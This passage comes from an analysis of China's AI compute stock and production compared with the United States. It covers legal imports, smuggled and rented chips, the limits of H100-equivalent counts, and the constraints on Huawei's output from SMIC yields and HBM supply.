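Legal imports are the most certain part of the count of China's chips. Nvidia and AMD are public companies, and from late 2022 the chips they sold to China were mostly designed for that market, so sales of those chips are a good guide to Chinese purchases. The figure for Nvidia's A100 is the least certain of the legal import figures because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide before the first American restrictions.

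Zakaria attributes about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100e to Huawei's 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine other designers, including Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, had sold about 1.2 million chips, but these were so slow that they added only about 200,000 H100e. The range does not fully account for uncertainty about whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds in practice.

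Chinese industry looks much stronger when chips are counted by unit. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 per cent in a year, while Huawei's had risen from just over 300,000. Huawei has nearly caught up in the number of chips sold in China, but unit counts are a poor measure of compute because one firm's chips may be several times as fast as the other's.

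Official Chinese figures provide an outside check on ChinaTalk's estimates. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a government total of 788,000 PFLOPS for June 2025, in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about one PFLOPS at that precision, so this equals roughly 800,000 H100e. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official speech that gave 1.59 million PFLOPS for the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100e if it uses the same precision. That falls between ChinaTalk's total for legal and home-made chips (1.4 million) and its total with smuggled chips (1.8 million). The match is less reassuring because the official figure doubled in six months, when IDC had forecast growth of about a third, and the government may have changed what it counts.

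The other check starts from demand. Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need for the models they train and serve, and also reached 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk presents this as a cross-check on the supply figure, but Corvino calls his method the less precise of the two and admits it involves a lot of guesswork. Zakaria is confident of his own total only to within an order of magnitude. Both estimates are so uncertain that their close agreement is partly luck.

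### Smuggled chips

The smuggling estimate has the widest range in the table relative to its size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's. At the upper end, smuggled chips would provide more compute than China's legal and domestically made chips combined.

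Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege were diverted or went missing, which come to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of this total. The US Justice Department has indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported some 50,000 more Nvidia processors than Nvidia could count at Megaspeed's sites, a gap equivalent to about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts the total because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

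Epoch AI then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling, but the evidence for this step is thin. It assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted compute has been detected, with a median of 25 per cent, a rate it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discounts, 300,000 detected H100e would imply a total of 375,000 at the highest detection rate and 3 million at the lowest. The assumed rate therefore affects the estimate far more than the details of any one case.

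For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use vendors. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the cases. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the cases. Averaging narrowed the range, which is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. Both estimates use some of the same chips and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

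The grey-market method came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000 chips. The gap is wider in H100e (159,000 for Epoch AI and 103,000 for CNAS) because Epoch AI assumes that fewer of the chips were old A100s. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and added its own estimate for 2025. Its total is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because it assumes fewer of Nvidia's newest chips in 2025. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they share so much evidence that their agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would provide. A single new case can also change them, as when news of the Supermicro indictment raised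 ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the Supermicro case's ratio of compute to dollars, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. A gap this large supports the view that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

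The compute smuggled into China is small compared with what the US is building. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in two years, and compares this with one or two leading AI supercomputers. By mid-2026, Colossus 2 alone had 1.1 million H100e, well above the median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

### Rented chips

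American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. Rented chips are the largest category in ChinaTalk's count. The biggest variable in the estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zakaria added other projects in South-East Asia, smaller allowances for American, European and other Asian data centres, and a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would answer.

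*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure assumes that Chinese customers could rent all the cloud compute left after American AI developers have rented theirs. The lower figure is more likely, according to the analysis, because it fits the deals reported so far, which come nowhere near 9 million. The width of the range shows how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows.

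ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This objection seems weak, because the exchanges that need fast links during training are between chips inside the data centre, and the distance to the engineers matters much less. A commenter who made this point suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a greater obstacle. Rented chips are often newer than those Chinese firms can buy at home, so for some work a rented H100e may be worth more than a domestic one.

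### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

Rated arithmetic speed is a bad guide to the usefulness of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. The rules limited arithmetic speed, so Nvidia cut the H20's to about 15 per cent of an H100's but gave the chip very fast memory. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

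Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. These chips make up three quarters of China's legally imported AI chips by number, but count as only 224,000 H100e, or just under half of the imported compute. If one H20 counted as one H100 for inference, legal imports would rise from 460,000 to 1.7 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's total for China from 2.8 million to 4.1 million. Re-rating America's chips in the same way would change their total less, because Nvidia's B200, for example, exceeds the H100 by about the same factor in memory bandwidth as in arithmetic. By this rough measure, China would have access to nearly a fifth of the world's inference capacity, compared with 14 per cent of its rated arithmetic.

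For training, H100e can instead overstate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia's A800 and H800, also made for China, match the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but have slower connections to other chips, which H100e doesn't measure. It also leaves out repairs, and ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI, since AI is a parallel computing problem and developers can use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds that a single total measures only part of what matters. Huawei's chips support this point, since they fall much further behind Nvidia's in training than in inference.

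In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It should compare chips more fairly for inference, though most national totals still use H100 equivalents.

### Why new output outweighs the existing stock

These totals go out of date quickly. Total compute has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, so about 60 per cent of it is less than a year old. Sales grew even faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI.

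The proportion depends on the growth rate. The table compares 2.5-fold growth with a hypothetical slowdown to 1.5-fold and with 3.3-fold growth. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* calculates the 3.3-fold figure as the average growth of the total stock since 2022.

| Age of chips | Growth of 1.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 33% | 60% | 70% |
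| One to two years | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| Two to three years | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| Over three years | 30% | 6% | 3% |

If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, a country's share at the end of the year is 0.4 times its share at the start plus 0.6 times its share of that year's sales. If the United States starts with 72 per cent and takes 78 per cent of new compute, it will have just under 76 per cent a year later. A country with 10 per cent that acquired nothing would fall to 4 per cent in one year and 1.6 per cent in two. To go from 10 to 25 per cent in a year, it would have to obtain 35 per cent of that year's sales. Smuggling must also grow 2.5-fold a year to keep supplying the same share of the world's compute.

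Nvidia should ship 23 million H100e in 2026, so even a generous estimate of China's stock, 2.8 million, equals only about six weeks of Nvidia's production. Huawei's output for the year, which Epoch AI estimates at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, is a better guide to China's future position than the chips China has accumulated.

While the stock of AI chips keeps growing, how long each chip lasts has little effect on total compute. If every chip failed after three years, the world would lose only 6 per cent of its compute, because so little of it comes from chips that old. Better designs also displace older ones before they wear out. By January 2026, little more than three years after its release, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*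 (2026).

Wear matters more for China because nearly half of its legally imported compute comes from models that American rules had barred by October 2023. Those chips were more than two years old by the end of 2025. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, only 16 per cent of it would be that old. ChinaTalk's count does not subtract chips that have burnt out. If worldwide sales levelled off, durability would become decisive everywhere, because the working stock would equal a year's sales multiplied by the number of years a chip lasts.

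### Private owners and public power

Most American AI compute belongs to five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This share is close to the 72 per cent located in the United States only by coincidence, because these companies also own data centres abroad and the American total includes other owners, such as SpaceX.

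Owning chips also doesn't mean using them to build frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute at that time. Google and Meta use much of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and Google rents out more to cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Because ownership is a poor guide to use, Epoch AI now publishes separate figures on use, which its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes.

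The wartime comparison also depends on how much compute a government could direct. In 1944 the American government was the customer for the bombers and tanks in the production tables. Today private customers pay for most AI compute, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that governments' share of large AI clusters has shrunk. To use more of the American total, Washington would have to outbid those customers or compel the owners to turn them away. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) warns that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to establish government control. For example, it finds that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland.

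Likewise, the "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership data means companies based there, and does not imply that the state owns the chips. The Chinese government can physically reach the legal, home-made and smuggled chips on its territory, which ChinaTalk estimates at about 1.8 million H100e. It cannot physically reach the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a foreign government could order the provider to cut off access to them. The number of chips on each country's soil is therefore the more relevant comparison for a crisis, and the United States leads by about seven to one on that measure, according to the import data.

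About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so releasing the stockpile to the mainland would add more compute than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count.

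## How many AI chips each side can make

Because compute is growing so fast, a country's future share depends mainly on new production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also slower, so their estimated computing power is 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, the figure reaches only 6 per cent. Chinese companies can carry out every stage of production, but they lose more of their output to defects than their foreign rivals do, and they have barely begun to make high-bandwidth memory.

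### From wafer to finished chip

Production begins with the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A fab prints many dies on a wafer and cuts them apart. TSMC does this for Nvidia, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does it for Huawei. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production.

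SMIC is behind largely because export controls keep it from buying extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Instead, it uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and builds up each fine layer in several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. The extra exposures slow production, raise costs and create more chances for error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5–7 nm-class processes until at least the end of the decade, and TSMC to have about twice the transistor density throughout.

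SMIC's yield, the share of its dies that work, is lower too. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put it below 50 per cent at 7 nm, compared with 90 per cent for TSMC. Much depends on the size of the die, because a larger one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

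Here A is the die's area, D is the average number of defects per unit area, and e is about 2.718. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's small Kirin phone dies work, then calculates the yield of a very large die with the same defect density. The formula also gives the two middle rows below.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies without a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (one of two dies) | 400 | 35% |
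| Ascend 910C (one of two dies) | 665 | 18% |
| Very large AI die | 800 | 12% |

The 70 per cent is an assumption, and the formula undercounts usable chips when makers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest. Still, the calculation helps explain why Huawei gave the Ascend 950 smaller dies than the 910C. On these figures, a wafer produces more than three times as many working dies at the smaller size, because more fit on it and a larger share work.

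The drawback is that the chip is slower, at about 0.5 H100e instead of 0.8. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire sees this drop in performance as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling and that TSMC made most or all of the earlier Ascend dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. They expected this stock to run out by mid-2026.

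SMIC probably has enough wafer capacity to take over. Patel and colleagues forecast that it could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.1 million dies. If roughly 140 dies fit on a wafer and 35 per cent of them work, making those dies would take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of the capacity forecast for 2026.

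Huawei's Yu Chengdong is less optimistic. He has acknowledged that China's advanced chip capacity cannot meet demand for both phone chips and AI chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Both views could be right if phones use much of that capacity. Huawei could then make more AI dies by making fewer phones, but it could not get more high-bandwidth memory this way.

HBM consists of memory dies stacked eight or twelve high. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, but export controls cut Huawei off from the latest products of all three. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to make a substitute. In October 2026 it planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation, within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked. About 70 per cent of SK Hynix's chips worked, according to the Reuters report summarised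 in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). At those rates, CXMT has to start making 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number that work.

*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links CXMT's decision to start production to China's memory shortage and restrictions on importing equipment. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that by late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a supplier it had not named. CXMT could reach mass production of HBM3E in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

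Until now Huawei has relied mainly on foreign HBM. Chinese companies acquired 13 million stacks around the end of 2024, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips. Samsung alone supplied 7 million of those stacks in the month between when the US announced controls on HBM and when it began enforcing them, according to Patel and colleagues.

Once the dies and memory are ready, an assembler mounts them side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring connects them. An Nvidia Blackwell package holds two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so one bad part can waste nine good ones. Manufacturers therefore test the parts before assembly and the finished chip afterward.

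China is much stronger at this stage. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for other companies for decades, but Epoch AI still assumes that a fifth of Huawei's 910C packages fail. Some weak chips also seem to get through testing, since Blablová and Rahman describe the domestic supply as high in defects. In DeepSeek's tests, which McGuire cites, the 910C delivered 60 per cent of an H100's performance, well below the roughly 80 per cent that its rated speed implies.

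### Fewer chips and weaker chips

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on the memory Huawei could obtain, matching each memory source to the chips that can use it. The last column below uses ratings of 0.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) for the 950 and 0.8 for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
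| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei's 950PR works around the HBM shortage. A model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then writes its answer token by token (decode). Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory, so slow memory slows it down less. Decode needs fast memory because it fetches the model's weights again and again. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and saved its HBM for the 950DT, which reaches 4 terabytes a second.

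The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Epoch AI. Reaching it would require a strong second half, because Huawei shipped only 572,000 chips in China in the first six months, according to IDC. The 950DT is the most doubtful part of the total, because Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told journalists in September that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Even if every 950DT were delayed until 2027, Huawei would still make about 720,000 H100e, and its output would fall only from 3.8 to 3.1 per cent of Nvidia's.

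The gap is so large because Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei (5.9 million compared with 1.5 million), and its average chip is rated 6.6 times as high (3.9 H100e compared with 0.59). Multiplying the two ratios gives about 26, which Epoch AI rounds to 25.

In 1944 the Allies could make up for weaker weapons because they made about three times as many munitions as the Axis. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, so it would have to make about 39 million of them, at their current average speed, to match the total computing power of Nvidia's output for 2026.

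### What home-made memory can support

Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also modelled how many AI chips Huawei could make with HBM from CXMT and XMC alone. In this model, CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. These figures come from SemiAnalysis. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Huawei receives all of XMC's output and 75 per cent of CXMT's, but its share of CXMT's output falls to 65 per cent by 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it.

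Turning a memory wafer into part of a finished chip takes five months. This delay and the gradual increase in capacity during the year cut 2026 output to a quarter of what CXMT's year-end capacity would suggest.

On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 120,000 H100e in 2026 and just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia, with 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 per cent in the next two years, reaches nearly 100 million by 2028. Huawei's share therefore rises from about 0.5 per cent to 1 per cent. The estimates are uncertain, but even at the extremes Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's. If SMIC or the packaging companies ran short before the memory makers did, Huawei would produce less.

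| Nvidia's output divided by Huawei's, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | about 200 | about 100 |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

In 2026 the gap comes almost entirely from a shortage of memory. By 2028 CXMT's expansion closes much of that shortage, but Nvidia's chips do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, so Huawei's slower processors become almost as large a handicap as the memory shortage.

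This baseline is too low a forecast for a self-sufficient Huawei because it leaves out the 950PR, which needs no HBM. That chip adds 380,000 H100e to the 120,000 made with Chinese HBM, for a 2026 total of about 500,000, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published roadmap through 2029 includes no further chips of this kind, though the company could change its plans if the HBM shortage lasts.

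In one of several tests of this result, Epoch AI assumed that in 2028 Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply. The extra memory would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, still only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. It would cost more than $40 billion at a conservative $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its capacity for ordinary memory (DRAM) by 2030 and to devote over 30 per cent of it to HBM, up from 9 per cent. Epoch AI goes further and assumes that China as a whole will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by then, with 30 per cent for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, but Nvidia would still make about seven times as much even if its output had not grown since 2028. The estimate also depends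 on guesses about the Ascend 980, a chip that Huawei has yet to describe. If the chip is as fast as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would need to make 3 to 4.5 million of them. The upper figure is about as many chips as Nvidia sold in 2025.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, because its chips have high bandwidth for their arithmetic speed. By bandwidth, its output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028, which still leaves Nvidia more than 30 times ahead. This may be the fairer comparison for work such as decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth.

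### Where the estimates differ

McGuire published his estimate in December 2025, after the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200 to China. He opposed the decision, arguing in part that Huawei was no real rival to Nvidia. The table compares his figures for 2026 with the others. The shares for Patel and colleagues' two scenarios use a rating of 0.8 H100e for the 910C and Epoch AI's total for Nvidia.

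| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's chips | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2026) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | under 4% |
| McGuire, median case (December 2025) | 1 million | 6.75 million | about 2% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only (September 2025) | 250,000–300,000 | – | about 1% |
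| Patel and colleagues, if HBM were plentiful | over 5 million | – | about 17% |

McGuire starts from public estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 and assumes rapid growth without working out where the memory would come from. In his aggressive case, Huawei doubles its output again in 2027, to 4 million chips, but its share falls to 2 per cent because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's volume is between his two cases, and its count for Nvidia is lower than his.

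Patel and colleagues came closest to identifying the binding constraint. They estimated that, with enough HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, many times what Chinese memory alone would allow. They also expected Huawei's total output to fall in 2026, but it seems to have nearly doubled. They had dismissed slower types of memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, but Huawei then built half its chips for the year around them.

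All three estimates put Huawei far behind, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's expansion from SemiAnalysis, and McGuire cites SemiAnalysis on Huawei's production and Nvidia's future chips. A large error in SemiAnalysis' figures would affect more than one estimate.

Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huxiu reports a smaller rise of 20 to 50 per cent in two months and attributes it mainly to the cost of HBM.

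### How China could rise faster

In 2025, Huawei published a three-year plan to double the speed of its chips with each generation. The figures below are from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, with speed measured in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Original date | Speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 144 | 4 |
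| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 | 288 | 14.4 |

Huawei is now ahead of this schedule. In September 2026 it announced that two versions of the Ascend 960 would be ready one to three quarters early, according to Caixin's *华为宣布下代芯片昇腾960及NPO超节点产品量产计划 瞄准智能体需求* (2026). Cooter reports in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (2026) that the next chip will arrive nine months ahead of plan.

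In the most quoted comparison between Nvidia and Huawei, Epoch AI and McGuire both expect Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. That is roughly the lead of Nvidia's Rubin over Huawei's 950. If Huawei's 960 were on sale early that year, Rubin would be about nine times as fast as Huawei's best chip.

Finishing a chip design early does not increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's 960 is twice as fast as the 950DT, but its 288 gigabytes of HBM are three times as much as in the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. A given supply of HBM would therefore provide a third less compute if it were used in 960s instead of 950DTs.

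SMIC's next process, N+4, will raise density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the fourfold improvement between Huawei's 950 and 970 has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies fail more often, and losing a package costs more when it is larger. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will nearly match Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived.

Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. A two-layer chip can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals can take short vertical paths instead of long horizontal ones. Huawei reports that folding part of its 2026 phone chip raised density by 54 per cent. It also reports a 41 per cent cut in power and a 13 per cent increase in top clock speed, but the chip cannot achieve both at once because the power saving depends on running it more slowly.

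Stacking phone chips is far easier than stacking AI chips. At the defect rate in the earlier table, about half of all pairs of phone dies would have no defects, compared with 1 or 2 per cent of pairs of 800 mm² dies. AI chips also produce hundreds of watts of heat, while a phone chip produces perhaps 10.

China has experience with the bonding process used to stack chips. Its memory maker YMTC already uses it for flash storage, and Huawei plans to practise it on several generations of phones. Huawei's first stacked Ascend AI chip is not due until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies made on TSMC's much denser 1.6 nm process.

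Larger linked systems, such as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, could help sooner. By September Huawei was testing a 256,000-card training cluster, according to ifeng. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years. He says the company chose the cluster's size with such models in mind.

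Better connections let chips achieve more of their rated speed, but the number of chips still limits how many such systems Huawei can build. At 0.5 H100e each, 256,000 cards would provide about 130,000 H100e, an eighth of Colossus 2. If they were all 950DTs, they would take four fifths of the 320,000 in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, they contain at least 384,000 chips. McGuire calculates that even in his aggressive case, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 such systems and about 600 of the larger SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

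Better software could also get more work out of the same chips. Liao says the gap with Nvidia has narrowed greatly in the past 18 months because frontier laboratories increasingly write their own low-level code and use new compilers, so they depend less on Nvidia's CUDA. He has an interest in saying so, but there is some independent support. DeepSeek has released programming tools that let developers use the same interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to Huxiu. Huawei also added hardware to the 950 that supports CUDA's underlying programming model. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories and Huawei could improve CANN together, much as American laboratories helped improve CUDA, but that CANN is still years behind. If better software doubled the useful work from every Ascend chip and Nvidia's chips did not improve, a 25-fold gap would shrink to about 13-fold.

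### Other Chinese makers and the Sugon 8000

Huawei is one of several Chinese AI chip designers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon are likely to expand their share of the country's AI servers, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also increasing production. If Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes, total Chinese output in 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's.

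Other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Huawei cannot use the stacks that go to them. If they got as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei does, adding their share of CXMT's HBM would raise the Chinese total in 2028 from 1 per cent of Nvidia's output to about 1.5 per cent.

Including chips from companies other than Nvidia and Huawei also increases the US advantage. McGuire estimates that Google's chips in 2025 added about a third to Nvidia's total compute, while 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would add only 12 per cent to Huawei's under his aggressive assumptions. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone have more than twice the compute of all the chips Huawei will make that year.

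The Sugon 8000, in Zhengzhou, is the best argument that Chinese industry can already build large systems without foreign parts. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes it as the country's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI cards. It began operating in the summer of 2026 in a hall of only about 2,000 square metres, with its equipment cooled by immersion in liquid. The article reports that the cluster could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for tokens if it ran only inference.

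If that is right, 10 to 20 such clusters, with 1 to 2 million cards in total, could serve all of China's current demand for inference. Huawei makes about that many chips in a year, which suggests that domestic production is more useful than a comparison with Nvidia implies. But the figure excludes training, and demand is growing quickly. Xu, whose company would gain from showing that it could supply the market, says that domestic production still falls far short of demand. The cluster's computing power is also hard to judge from the number of cards alone. If each card were as fast as an Ascend 950, the Sugon 8000 would have about 50,000 H100e, less than a twentieth of Colossus 2.

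### What could hold Nvidia back

To meet the forecast of nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, Nvidia would have to double its output each year from 23 million in 2026. TSMC would have to expand its packaging as well as its production of logic dies. It measures package size in multiples of the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it plans to raise the maximum from 5.5 in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. Larger packages hold more processors and memory, but each takes up more of a production line. If a line handled the same total area in both years, it would finish only about 40 per cent as many packages of the largest size in 2028 as in 2026. Nvidia has also had trouble assembling its 72-processor racks, and recent reports suggest that the denser racks for its Rubin Ultra chip have been delayed to 2028.

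Memory may be the harder limit. Nvidia already uses about half the world's HBM, so its production cannot grow much by taking a larger share. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants through 2030, but Xu does not expect worldwide supply to catch up with demand until around 2029, and perhaps later in China.

Nvidia is responding to the memory shortage by using less memory per chip. Early reports said the Rubin Ultra would have 1 terabyte of HBM, but the company is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 assumes 256 gigabytes per chip. Nvidia's rated compute can therefore keep growing quickly despite the shortage, although chips with less memory will be less useful for some work than their rated speed suggests.

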